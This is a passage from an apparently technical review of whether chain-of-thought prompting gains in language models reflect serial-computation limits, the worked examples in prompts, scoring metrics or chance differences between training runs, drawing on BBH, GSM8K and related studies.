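A limit on serial computation should matter more as problems get longer. Kurtulush tested this on three models with 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters. On GSM8K, the models could write at most 32 tokens when they had to answer at once and 2,048 when they could write out steps. The table shows the 32-billion-parameter model's GSM8K scores by the number of calculations in the reference solution.

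| Calculations | Problems | Answer-only | With steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 54.2 | 97.9 |
| 2–3 | 444 | 53.8 | 94.8 |
| 4–6 | 294 | 18.0 | 91.5 |
| 7 or more | 14 | 7.1 | 92.9 |

Without written steps, accuracy is the same for problems that need one, two or three calculations, then drops sharply for those that need more, while with steps it hardly falls. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, accuracy declines more steadily, from 45.5% to 15.4% without steps and from 88.3% to 82.7% with them.

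Kurtulush reports the same trend on HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, but those figures can't be right. The answer-only scores by difficulty imply an overall score of about 16%, while the study's main table gives 62.2% for the same model.

Memorization of the published questions doesn't explain the GSM8K result. When Kurtulush changed the names and numbers in the questions, writing steps still gave all three models an advantage of about 60 to 65 points. But longer problems also have more text to understand and more places to go wrong. The short limit reduces both total computation and serial depth, and Kurtulush acknowledges that the design can't separate their effects.

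### Whether the BBH questions are long enough

The experiments fit the view that models do serial work when they write out steps, and that they don't do this work in one forward pass. But a limit of the architecture could explain the flat scaling curves only if the BBH questions exceeded that limit, and they are far too short to do so.

Kurtulush calculated how long a prompt must be before the theorem on lookup tables applies to the smallest of the three models, which has 28 layers. The required number of tokens has more than 10³⁴ digits. Even a single-layer network of the same width would need a prompt of about 10⁷⁶ tokens. The circuit theorems give no specific length. They establish that every fixed network fails once prompts are long enough, but a network could still handle every question anyone will ever ask.

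BBH questions involve only a few operations. A web of lies question about five people has one opening statement and four claims, each of two kinds, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns. In the object-tracking task, five objects and five swaps give 10⁵ = 100,000 possible sequences, and seven of each give 21⁷, about 1.8 billion. Even so, a network that combines the swaps in pairs needs only three rounds to process seven of them. A network with dozens of layers has enough layers to do this, and could also follow the swaps one at a time.

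Models' actual failures don't follow the boundaries between complexity classes either. Tracking shuffled objects is in TC⁰ with three objects and NC¹-complete with five, but the Llama and Qwen models that Mehrafarin and Konstas tested scored close to chance on both versions when they answered without writing out steps. They did better than chance on navigate but not on web of lies, though both tasks are in TC⁰.

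PaLM's results on the coin problem support the same point. Wei and colleagues report that, with answer-only prompting, the largest PaLM solved the problem when two people handled the coin, as in the worked examples, but failed with three or four people. If four people each either flip the coin or leave it alone, there are 16 possible cases. A network with 540 billion parameters has the capacity for 16 cases, so PaLM failed because it had not learned a procedure that carried over to slightly longer questions.

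That leaves a weaker form of the view, in which the architecture could do the computation in one pass but training had not taught the model how. On this view, the model has no hidden ability that a better answer-only prompt would bring out. An experiment in the GSM8K paper, which Kurtulush cites, supports the weaker form. A 6-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on GSM8K solved 20.6% of the problems when trained to write out solutions and 5.2% when trained to give only the answer. Clumsy prompting can't explain the lower figure, because the model had been trained to answer that way. More training or more layers might have raised it. In Kurtulush's tests, the answer-only score on GSM8K rose from 23.1% for the 28-layer Qwen model to 39.9% for the 64-layer one, although the deeper model also had more than four times as many parameters.

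## The view that the example prompts do part of the work

The worked examples that Suzgun and colleagues wrote for each BBH task show how to solve it. One example for Boolean expressions opens with a reminder to evaluate brackets first, then "not", then "and", then "or". It then evaluates the inner bracket and substitutes the result into the expression. The answer-only prompt states only that the answer is False. The two prompts therefore differ in how much of the method they show, as well as in whether the model writes out steps. A steep scaling curve may partly reflect how well models copy a method rather than whether they can find one themselves.

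The worry is greatest for tasks where every question takes the same steps. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this about the coin and last-letter problems, and *Watch Your Steps* has relevant data for BBH. It rewrites the worked examples as traces of a program, with a named function for each step, so that the steps a model writes for different questions are easy to compare. The table gives the entropy of these sequences of steps for a 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on the six flat tasks. Zero means the same sequence every time, and higher values mean more variety. The accuracy figures are for ordinary chain-of-thought prompts.

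| Flat task | Entropy of step sequences | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Web of lies | 0.00 | 100.0 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 0.00 | 100.0 |
| Salient translation error detection | 0.03 | 70.5 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 1.09 | 73.7 |
| Navigate | 1.98 | 97.9 |
| Formal fallacies | 4.15 | 57.4 |

On web of lies and shuffled objects, a model can follow the example's steps and substitute new names. Formal fallacies requires many different proofs, and the model did barely better than guessing on it. Variety doesn't always make a task hard, though, since the model did well on navigate, whose problems also vary.

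*Watch Your Steps* argues that worked examples teach the model new strategies as well as unlocking ones it already has. Part of the evidence is mistakes in which each step looks right but the model combines them wrongly. For example, the model identifies Santi Cazorla as a soccer player, then checks whether scoring a touchdown fits with rugby. Such mistakes account for 22% of the wrong solutions, and over 80% of these mistakes come from the Dyck languages, geometric shapes and formal fallacies tasks. The model may have learned the wrong procedure from the examples, but the Cazorla mistake could also be a copying slip.

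### Worked examples with invalid logic

If models learn the method from the examples, bad logic in the examples should hurt their performance. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this with Codex on all the BBH tasks, using answer-only examples, valid worked examples and worked examples they had deliberately made invalid. One invalid step, from the date understanding task, reads "If tomorrow is 11/12/2019, then today is 11/12/2018." The example still ends with the correct date for a year ago, 11/11/2018.

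On average, prompts with valid examples scored highest, those with invalid examples scored slightly lower, and both beat answer-only prompting. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that valid reasoning in the prompt is not the main cause of the gains. The mistakes they found in the original prompts for three of the flat tasks had already suggested this. The multistep arithmetic example, for instance, gives −61 times −3 as 123 instead of 183. *Watch Your Steps* corrects another mistake in the movie recommendation prompt, which had split the title "They Shoot Horses, Don't They" into two answer options.

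The experiment has several limits. It tested only one model, so it can't show how invalid examples affect a scaling curve. The team wrote only one version of each invalid example, and another might have done better or worse. These examples also kept the correct final answers. The average leaves out a lot of variation across tasks, since no type of prompt was best on all of them.

The invalid examples also kept much that was right. The one for Boolean expressions asks for the value of "not ((not not True))". It keeps the reminder about brackets and the order of operations, then makes two mistakes:

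1. It reduces "not not True" to "not True", on the grounds that English does not allow multiple negatives.
2. It reduces "not ((not True))" to "not True" by the same logic.

Each mistake flips the value, so the two cancel out and the answer, False, is correct. A model could still learn from this example to simplify the inner bracket first. *Shape of Thought* (2025) similarly suggests that models can learn from training solutions with wrong final answers because many of the individual steps are still correct.

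### Which parts of an example matter

Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) made more drastic changes in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. In one of their examples, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid solution is 32 + 42 = 74 and 74 − 35 = 39. The invalid one is 42 − 32 = 10, then 10 + 35 = 45, then 45 − 6 = 39, although the problem contains no 6. They tested text-davinci-002 on GSM8K and on Bamboogle, a set of questions that require combining facts. The GSM8K scores are percentages of correct answers, and the Bamboogle scores measure overlap with the right answer.

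| Examples in the prompt | GSM8K | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4 | 20.6 |
| Valid steps | 48.5 | 45.2 |
| Invalid steps | 39.5 | 39.4 |
| Steps in jumbled order | 23.1 | 33.8 |
| Steps unrelated to the question | 11.0 | 23.9 |

Wang and colleagues stress that prompts with invalid reasoning examples reach over 80% of the score of prompts with valid ones. The invalid examples keep 73% of the gain over answer-only prompting on GSM8K and 76% on Bamboogle, which is still a lot given that they contain almost no useful reasoning. The order and relevance of the steps mattered more than their validity. When the steps were unrelated to the question, the model often wrote about something else, such as cats and dogs.

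The model did not imitate the invalid logic. When its final answer was right, its steps were nearly always sound, and its mistakes were of the same kinds as with valid examples. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had mostly learned to reason in training and that the examples mainly showed it what a solution should look like. *Watch Your Steps* describes a similar case in sports understanding. When the example procedure left out one of the two sports to be compared, the Claude model took the missing sport from the earlier text and scored 98.4%, against 97.4% with the intact procedure.

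However, Wang and colleagues did not test the coin problem or shuffled objects, because the solutions are so repetitive that the researchers' changes to the example prompts would not have worked well. These are the tasks where copying is the most plausible explanation.

In *Text and Patterns*, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) tested the 62-billion-parameter PaLM on four tasks, including two from BIG-bench. In one version of the prompt, they replaced numbers, dates or sporting activities with placeholders such as Greek letters. In another, they inserted false steps, such as 5 + 3 = 7 or a claim that two days after 2 February is 6 February.

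| Task | Answer-only | Normal steps | Placeholders | False steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 10.1 | 27.4 | 25.7 | 24.4 |
| Date understanding | 31.6 | 45.2 | 37.4 | 44.8 |
| Sorting numbers | 46.0 | 60.6 | 61.8 | 64.8 |
| Sports understanding | 71.1 | 93.7 | 92.1 | 46.0 |

False reasoning steps in the example prompts barely affected scores on three of the tasks, but they pushed the score on sports understanding below chance. The false sports examples assigned activities to the wrong sport, for instance by calling a basketball move part of soccer. A word problem largely specifies what to calculate, so a bad example does little harm. In sports understanding, the example shows which two facts to compare, and PaLM seems to have relied on it.

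Even the word order of the steps can matter. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh rewrote the steps in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars* ("With 5 toys, Shawn started"). The score on GSM8K fell only to 23.2%, but sports understanding fell to 68.3% and date understanding to 30.8%, both slightly below their scores with answer-only prompting. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh suggest that the new order disrupts tasks where the answer comes from the wording of the steps rather than an equation.

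### More examples and newer models

BBH prompts contain only three examples, which may be too few for faulty reasoning to lower accuracy much. In *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on newer models, including Llama 3.1, with up to 40 faulty examples. Accuracy hardly changed with four or five, but it fell by about half on GSM8K and date understanding with 40 examples whose steps were wrong.

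Wrong answers in the examples hurt the model's performance on the coin problem, while wrong steps did little harm, even when there were many. When the examples had correct steps but swapped "yes" and "no" at the end, the model increasingly learned to swap them too. It therefore matters more that Schaeffer and colleagues kept the correct answers, since several BBH tasks also have only two possible answers.

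Yang and colleagues also gave models examples from a different task, such as sports questions before a GSM8K problem. The models still did arithmetic, and some of these prompts worked almost as well as examples of word problems and clearly better than a bare instruction to think step by step. Sports examples can't teach a method for word problems, so much of their benefit must come from showing the general form of a worked solution.

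For recent models, even that may be unnecessary. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models on GSM8K and harder mathematics problems. Every prompt told the model to reason step by step. Worked examples seemed to help on GSM8K at first, but only because the scoring program took the last number in the response as the answer, while the models had put their answers in a box. After Cheng and colleagues fixed the program, the stronger models did about as well or better without examples. Replacing half of the text in the examples with "XXX" usually made little difference.

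The weaker and older models in the study, such as Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, did gain substantially from examples. Cheng and colleagues suggest that these models had not learned complex enough reasoning in training and needed the examples to supply it. PaLM and Codex are older still, so the Qwen2.5 results are weak evidence of how much those two models relied on their prompts.

Examples can also mislead models trained to reason at length. According to *From Harm to Help* (2025), such models sometimes copy steps, and even conclusions, from an example that only shares some wording with the question.

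### How far a demonstrated method carries over

A model that has learned a procedure from an example should also apply it to larger problems. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, tested this on Blocksworld, a planning problem in which a solver rearranges blocks into a given stack. In the simplest version, all the blocks start unstacked, so the solver only has to find the bottom block and add the others in order. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on this version with increasingly specific prompts.

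| Prompt | Where the method applies | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | – | 3.8 |
| "Let's think step by step" | any problem | 5.0 |
| Examples that justify each action | any planning problem | 6.9 |
| Examples that unstack everything, then rebuild | any Blocksworld problem | 51.3 |
| Examples that stack blocks from the table | only this version | 59.3 |

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns rather than learn general procedures, and that worked examples help only when they are extremely specific. GPT-4's score of 51.3% doesn't fit this well, because the prompt it was given contains a method for every Blocksworld problem. But that method still covers only one kind of puzzle, as each BBH prompt does, and the general prompts had almost no effect.

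Their other result is harder to dismiss. The examples used stacks of two or three blocks, and accuracy fell sharply with every prompt as the test stacks grew towards 20 blocks. GPT-4-Turbo failed similarly on longer coin, last-letter and arithmetic problems.

PaLM's results on last letters are more mixed. When the examples used only two-word names, the largest PaLM did almost as well on three-word names and scored 63.0% on four-word names, while the 62-billion-parameter model scored 13.4% on the latter. The larger model was better at applying the method to longer names, but neither had a fully general procedure. Web of lies in BBH can't be used to detect this weakness, because every question takes the same number of steps.

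### Who wrote the examples

The same method can produce very different results depending on who writes the examples. Wei and colleagues had three co-authors, A, B and C, independently write reasoning steps for the same example questions, without instructions on style. The scores below are for the largest LaMDA model.

| Task | Answer-only | Author A | Author B | Author C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 6.5 | 14.3 | 15.5 | 17.6 |
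| Date understanding | 21.5 | 26.8 | 27.4 | 25.5 |
| Sports understanding | 59.5 | 85.8 | 75.4 | 81.1 |
| Last letters | 5.8 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 68.1 |
| Coin problem | 49.0 | 99.6 | 77.5 | 71.4 |

All three authors' examples beat answer-only prompting on every task, so the gains don't depend on one person's style, but how large they are sometimes depends on who wrote the examples. On the coin problem, the gap between Author A's examples and Author C's is 28 points, while doubling LaMDA's size with A's examples added only 16. Author C's examples did worst on the coin problem but best on GSM8K, so it would be hard to pick the best prompt writer in advance.

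The order of the examples matters too. Across five random orders, the standard deviation on the coin problem was 0.3 points for co-author A's examples and 11.1 for co-author C's. Wei and colleagues suspect that several examples in a row with the same answer bias the model towards that answer. On list reversal, only one of the three co-authors wrote a prompt that worked.

The format of the examples still affected accuracy in 2024. When *Watch Your Steps* rewrote the examples as program traces that followed much the same strategy, Claude's accuracy rose from 73.7% to 87.9% on multistep arithmetic but fell from 53.3% to 40.0% on geometric shapes.

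### What the examples can't explain

The examples alone can't explain why scores rise with model size, because every model gets the same ones. Wei and colleagues point out that small models fail even when they only have to repeat the steps with new names. The scores therefore reflect an ability that grows with size, but it may be the ability to carry out a procedure that someone else supplied.

LaMDA stayed at chance on the coin problem when the steps in the examples came after the answer, so including the procedure in the prompt is not enough either.

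Leaving out the examples is a fairer test of whether a model can find the method. When Kojima and colleagues did so, text-davinci-002's accuracy on three shuffled objects still rose well above chance. The model must have found a workable method on its own for some questions, but it got nearly half of all the questions wrong. PaLM's accuracy on web of lies rose steeply with model size, but its prompts included worked examples. The results therefore show that the larger models could follow the chain of claims once shown how, but not that they would have done so without examples.

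## The view that the scoring makes the curves flat or steep

When a test marks answers only as right or wrong, a model gets no credit for coming closer to the right answer. If larger models come steadily closer, their scores stay flat until they begin to get answers right, then rise abruptly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that this probably explains the sudden jumps reported for language models. Their argument is about jumps, but it could also apply to a curve that hasn't risen yet, and it may help explain why PaLM's curves are so steep when the model writes out its steps.

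### How steady progress can look like a jump

The derivation starts from the cross-entropy loss on a single token. In many experiments this loss falls smoothly as models grow. Schaeffer and colleagues write it as a power law in the number of parameters *N*:

loss = (*N*/*c*)^*α*, where *c* is positive and *α* is negative.

The probability of getting one token right is then *p* = exp(−(*N*/*c*)^*α*), which also rises smoothly. But exact match gives credit only if every token is right, so accuracy on an answer of *L* tokens is about *p*^*L* if the errors are independent. The average number of wrong tokens, *L*(1 − *p*), changes much more evenly than accuracy. It is close to the token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer.

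Here is a made-up example with five-token answers, in which the loss halves from each model to the next.

| Loss per token | One token right | All five right | Wrong tokens out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 20% | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 0.8 | 45% | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| 0.4 | 67% | 13.5% | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 82% | 36.8% | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 60.7% | 0.5 |

The number of wrong tokens falls from the first model onward, while exact match barely changes between the first two models. A tester with only 20 questions would probably record an exact-match score of zero for both.

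Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea by having four GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Accuracy jumped with model size when the answer had four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the jump disappeared. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model got some answers exactly right. They also created a jump on purpose by giving image classifiers credit only for getting several images right in a row.

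In Wei's hand-made list of emergent BIG-bench tasks, only 4 of the 39 scoring methods examined produced any emergent abilities, and 2 of these accounted for over 92% of the cases. Those two were exact match and the multiple-choice grade, which gives 1 if the right option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise.

The 92% is weaker evidence than it looks, because BIG-bench uses these two methods for most of its tasks. When Suzgun and colleagues were choosing tasks for BBH, they had 85 left before they filtered by scoring method, and 78 of those, also 92%, used multiple choice or exact match. The comparison is rough because the 85 had already passed other filters, but the emergent tasks may just have been scored the way most BIG-bench tasks are.

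A better test is to score the same model on the same task two ways. Schaeffer and colleagues did this for tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped. They replaced the grade with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives to the options and the correct values (1 for the right option, 0 for the others). A lower score is better. LaMDA's Brier scores improved without a jump.

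They don't claim that language models can't have emergent abilities, and they acknowledge that token errors are not really independent.

### Whether a falling loss means progress

Wei and colleagues found that, in LaMDA models of up to 27 billion parameters, loss fell on six emergent BIG-bench tasks while scores stayed near chance. On three of the tasks, the model had to write its answer: arithmetic with modified rules, transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, and unscrambling words. A falling loss on these three is fairly good evidence of progress, since the model could write a huge number of other texts instead of the right answer, though some of the improvement may come from learning what an answer looks like.

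However, exact match doesn't fully explain the jumps on written answers. Wei and colleagues also looked at three such tasks using scoring methods that give partial credit, and the scores still jumped. Replying to the metric argument in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei points out that even the loss has a large kink on the transliteration task.

The other three tasks were multiple-choice, and on these the loss fell for both right and wrong options. Although the probabilities of the options must add up to 1, both losses can fall when a model becomes less confident. Suppose a small model always gives 99% to one of two options and picks the right one half the time. Its average loss on the right option is (0.01 + 4.61)/2 = 2.31, and its average loss on the wrong one is the same. A larger model that always gives 50% to each has a loss of 0.69 on both. Its loss is 70% lower, but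 it is no better at telling which option is right.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, make the same objection to the Brier score. On questions with four options, a model that ignores the question has an average Brier score of 1.5 if it always puts 100% on option A, and 0.75 if it always puts 25% on each option. Du and colleagues therefore treat 0.75 as chance level and count only scores below it as progress. By this standard, only the largest LaMDA model beat chance on the four tasks shown. They had to guess how Schaeffer and colleagues had scaled the scores, so this result is less certain than the general objection.

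Du and colleagues also trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them at many points during training. On MMLU and a similar set of Chinese exam questions, the models began to beat chance only when their training loss fell below about 2.2, whether the measure was accuracy, the probability of the right option or the Brier score. Three BIG-bench tasks showed a tipping point too. Accuracy on the exam questions climbed gradually after the threshold, so the curve bends rather than jumps, but the bend doesn't depend on all-or-nothing scoring. GSM8K, with written steps in the prompt, began to improve at about the same loss. They scored GSM8K only by exact match, so the *p*^*L* argument could still explain its late start.

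In a later paper on multiple-choice tests, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how closely results on individual questions followed training computation in five model families. On one set of science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when they used the log probability of the right answer. When they used its probability relative to the other options, the share fell to 40%. Switching to the Brier score didn't help. To predict multiple-choice scores, a forecaster also needs to know how the probabilities of the wrong options will change. This supports part of Du's objection, since a smooth curve for the right answer alone leaves out the wrong options, which also affect the score.

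Wei's main reply to the metric argument is that all-or-nothing scores often measure what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is of little use even though it is closer than −2.591. He thinks a smoother measure would be valuable if it could predict the jump, but when he wrote, he had seen no substantial evidence that one could. The evidence has since improved. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes work in which likelihood-based measures made results on MMLU and several other benchmarks over 80% predictable from 0.01% of the target computation. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that the choice of metric explains only some of the reported jumps. Researchers have also found sharp transitions in continuous measures and in models' internal representations.

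### The same rule for both prompts

The scoring can't explain the gap between the two prompts, whatever it does to each curve. On web of lies, PaLM answered the same questions under both prompts, and its final yes or no was scored by the same rule. Unreadable answers could lower one score more than the other, but Codex nearly always gave an answer under both prompts.

The cases where writing out reasoning steps makes small models worse and large ones better are also hard to explain by the metric. Wei uses chain-of-thought prompting as an example of emergence for this reason. Stretching or squeezing the score axis can make a gain look larger or smaller, but it can't turn a loss into a gain.

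The *p*^*L* formula doesn't explain the flat answer-only curve on web of lies either, since the answers, "yes" and "no", are about one token long. It fits multistep arithmetic better, because a model could get the first digit of an answer like 123 right and still score zero.

All-or-nothing scoring could also hide progress on a yes-or-no task if a model leans toward one answer. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 80% when the right answer is yes and 70% when it is no. It always picks "yes" and scores 50% on a balanced test, although a cutoff at 75% would separate the two kinds of question perfectly. The Brier score would not reveal this either, because the model's mean squared error is (0.2² + 0.7²)/2 = 0.265, slightly worse than the 0.25 of a model that always gives 50%. A tester would have to compare the probabilities across questions to find the difference.

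PaLM's answer-only score on web of lies could therefore hide some sensitivity to the right answer, but its answers were still wrong about half the time.

### How errors add up along a chain

The scoring may explain much more of the steepness of the chain-of-thought curve. *Emergent abilities and grokking (2023)*, a blog post, compares all-or-nothing tests to a one-metre hurdle. An athlete's jump height can grow steadily with training while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. The post adds that a chain of thought has many hurdles, because one wrong step can ruin the answer.

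In web of lies, a wrong step doesn't always ruin the answer. A mistake only flips the true-or-false value that the model carries along, and a second mistake flips it back. Suppose each step is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and let *q*ᵢ be the chance that the value is right after *i* steps. The value is right if it was right before and the step is right, or if it was wrong before and the step is wrong:

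*q*ᵢ = *p* *q*ᵢ₋₁ + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*ᵢ₋₁).

Subtracting one half from both sides gives *q*ᵢ − ½ = (2*p* − 1)(*q*ᵢ₋₁ − ½). Each step therefore multiplies the advantage over guessing by 2*p* − 1. The model starts with no mistakes, so *q*₀ = 1, and after *k* steps the accuracy is

(1 + (2*p* − 1)^*k*)/2.

A BBH item with five people has five statements, so *k* = 5 if reading the opening statement counts as a step. The table compares this with a task where any error makes the final answer wrong, such as a calculation with five operations, where accuracy is *p*⁵.

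| Each step right | True-or-false chain | Any error fatal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 3.1% |
| 60% | 50.0% | 7.8% |
| 80% | 53.9% | 32.8% |
| 90% | 66.4% | 59.0% |
| 95% | 79.5% | 77.4% |
| 99% | 95.2% | 95.1% |

A model that gets four steps in five right scores 53.9% on the true-or-false chain, which is within the range of guessing on 250 questions. The same accuracy per step gives about 33% on the calculation, where guessing would score close to zero. True-or-false chains are therefore especially bad at revealing partial skill. When accuracy per step is near 100%, the two tasks behave almost identically, because a second error is rare and each percentage point of error per step lowers either score by about five points.

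A steady improvement could thus produce a curve like PaLM's. If the error rate per step fell sixfold from each PaLM size to the next, from 30% to 5% to about 0.8%, the scores would be about 50%, 80% and 96%. The smallest model would score about the same as guessing, even though it got 70% of its steps right.

The formula may also apply to answer-only prompts, if the network works through the links internally. Allowing for chance variation on 250 questions, the largest PaLM's 51.2% on web of lies is compatible with any reliability per link from 50% (guessing) to about 83%. A score of 99% with steps would need about 99.8% per link. The scoring would then magnify a perhaps modest improvement in reliability into a gap of nearly 50 points, but it wouldn't explain why writing the steps made each link more reliable.

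These figures assume that the model follows the chain instead of counting the lies, is equally reliable at every step, never corrects itself and copies its last value into the answer. The most important assumption is that errors at different steps are independent. Suppose a model gets every step right on 60% of the questions and guesses at every step on the rest. Its average reliability per step is 80%, as in the table, but its accuracy is 80% instead of 53.9%, because its errors are all in the questions where it guesses. If errors cluster like this, the curve is much less steep.

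PaLM's scores on the last-letter problem provide a rough check of the formula. If each word in a name were an independent chance to fail, the four-word score should be the square of the two-word score. PaLM with 62 billion parameters scored 85% on two words, which predicts 72% on four, but the chain-of-thought paper reports 13.4%. The largest PaLM scored 99% on two words, which predicts 98% on four, but the actual score was 63.0%. Names longer than those in the examples evidently made each step less reliable. Web of lies questions in BBH are all the same length, but the check shows that the simple formula can be far off.

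Wei and colleagues also point out that scoring only final answers doesn't explain why the quality of the intermediate steps suddenly rises above chance. The error model shows that the steps could have improved gradually, but checking whether they did would require grading each step that the three PaLM models wrote.

### Chance differences between training runs

Two models of the same size can also perform differently by chance. A random seed determines a network's starting parameters and usually the order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that mostly failed and one that mostly succeeded. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually,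 but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

Zhao and colleagues still found the two groups of runs when they replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer. So all-or-nothing scoring hadn't created the groups. There was also a real threshold, because highly successful runs first appeared at three layers. But most runs didn't succeed until the models were well above that size, so a researcher with one run per size could easily put the threshold too high.

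In a test on language models, researchers took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, randomly reset the last layer 80 times and trained each copy further. When 10% of the new training data came from MMLU, copies of the smaller model scored either near 0% or at least 25%, while copies of the larger model all scored around 25% or higher. Chance on MMLU is 25%, so much of the difference was in whether a copy had relearned to answer in the right format. This test differs considerably from training PaLM several times, which would have been far too expensive.

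With only one training run per size, luck could make a steady improvement look sudden. Suppose the chance of a successful run is 20%, 50% and 80% at three sizes. The probability that the two smaller models fail and the largest succeeds is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 32%. Nearly a third of such model families would appear to gain the ability suddenly at the largest size, even though the chance of success rises evenly. Such luck could affect where PaLM's chain-of-thought curve turns upwards, but it can't explain the gap between prompts, because the same trained models received both prompts.

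Zhao and colleagues use two measures from the BIG-bench paper to separate steady curves from sudden ones. Both start with the overall gain, which is the highest score minus the lowest, made negative if the highest score comes at a smaller model size than the lowest. Linearity divides this gain by the root mean square of the changes in score between neighbouring sizes. Breakthroughness divides it by the square root of the median squared change, which a single large jump hardly affects.

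| Scores at five sizes | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 80 | 2.1 | 80 |

Among the BIG-bench tasks with high breakthroughness, Berti and colleagues list figure-of-speech detection, periodic elements and modified arithmetic.

Neither linearity nor breakthroughness can classify a PaLM curve, because the two measures are always equal when there are only three model sizes. Three sizes give two changes in score, and the median of two numbers is the same as their mean. PaLM's answer-only scores on MultiArith (4.2, 7.3 and 42.2) look like a sudden jump, but both measures come to 1.5. For the scores with steps (15.8, 73.7 and 94.7), both come to 1.8.

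Wei accepts that the curves might look smooth if researchers trained models at many more sizes, but replies that they still couldn't predict the rise from the flat part of a curve. That is a fair point about forecasting. But to find out whether PaLM's ability to follow a chain of claims appeared suddenly or grew steadily, Google would have had to train models at more sizes between 8 and 540 billion parameters, and more than once at each size.

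## Whether models can do these tasks without writing steps

If one forward pass can't follow a chain of claims, models trained after PaLM should also score at chance on web of lies when they have to answer at once. If the problem was only PaLM's training, better-trained models should begin to answer such questions correctly without writing steps. The evidence since 2022 is mixed. Small open models still score at about chance on most of the tasks that didn't improve with model size, but the best models of late 2025 can often combine two facts, and sometimes three, without writing steps, which GPT-4 could hardly do.

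### PaLM with slightly more training

In October 2022, the same month as the BBH study, Tay and colleagues trained the PaLM models a little further on text from the same sources and called the results U-PaLM. PaLM had learned by predicting each token from the ones before it. In half of the new training examples, U-PaLM continued a text whose opening it could read in both directions. In the other half, it filled in gaps, some about three tokens long and others much longer. For the largest model, the extra training covered about 1.3 billion tokens and added 0.16% to the computation used to train it.

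Tay and colleagues compared the two models on 21 BIG-bench tasks, with five solved examples in the prompt and no written steps. Five of the tasks are also in BBH.

| Task | What the model has to do | PaLM 540B | U-PaLM 540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate | decide whether a walker returns to the start | 55.3 | 67.0 |
| Snarks | spot the sarcastic sentence | 69.1 | 86.1 |
| Hyperbaton | spot the natural order of adjectives | 54.2 | 59.9 |
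| Geometric shapes | name a figure from its drawing commands | 44.0 | 49.3 |
| Causal judgement | decide whether one thing caused another | 65.3 | 68.4 |

Of the five tasks, only navigate did not improve with model size in the survey of emergence. Its gain of 11.7 points suggests that PaLM had not reached the limit of what a network of its size can do in one pass. The smallest U-PaLM is stronger evidence, because with 8 billion parameters it beat the largest PaLM on both navigate and geometric shapes. Tay and colleagues think that reading the input in both directions helped. In navigate, PaLM processes each instruction without access to the later ones, while U-PaLM can use the whole route at every position.

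A model that scores 67% is still far from solving the task, and it could reach that score without following the route. A walker can return to the start only after an even number of steps, since every step away needs a step back. Suppose the answer is "no" for half of the questions, and half of those have an odd number of steps. A model that answers "no" when the number of steps is odd and "yes" otherwise would score 75%.

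PaLM had already scored 62.4% on navigate with the BBH study's answer-only prompt, so different examples in the prompt may account for more than half of U-PaLM's gain on that task. Tay and colleagues also chose some of the 21 tasks because PaLM did badly on them. Some of those low scores were probably due to chance, so a similar model would tend to do better on a second try. Chance is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, though, because U-PaLM did better on 19 of the 21 tasks.

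With written steps, the extra training raised the BBH score from 44.8 to 49.6. The training therefore improved the model under both prompts and did not replace written steps.

### Later models on BBH and arithmetic

Mehrafarin and Konstas tested small Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When the models answered without writing steps, they still scored near chance on web of lies, shuffled objects and multistep arithmetic. Their training data contained far more text than PaLM's, so more text is evidently not enough for models of this size to do these tasks without writing steps.

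Without writing steps, a larger model can do much better than a smaller one on at least one BBH task. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the 70-billion-parameter Llama answered 94% of the logical deduction questions with three objects correctly, while the 8-billion-parameter one answered about half correctly. However, logical deduction was not one of the tasks that did not improve with model size, and three objects is its easiest version.

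Other published comparisons are harder to use. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) compares two small chat models, Vicuna and Lion, on BBH without written steps. Lion's relative gains over Vicuna exceeded 100% on shuffled objects and geometric shapes. But a model that went from 10% to 20% on the five-object version of shuffled objects would double its score and still only match guessing.

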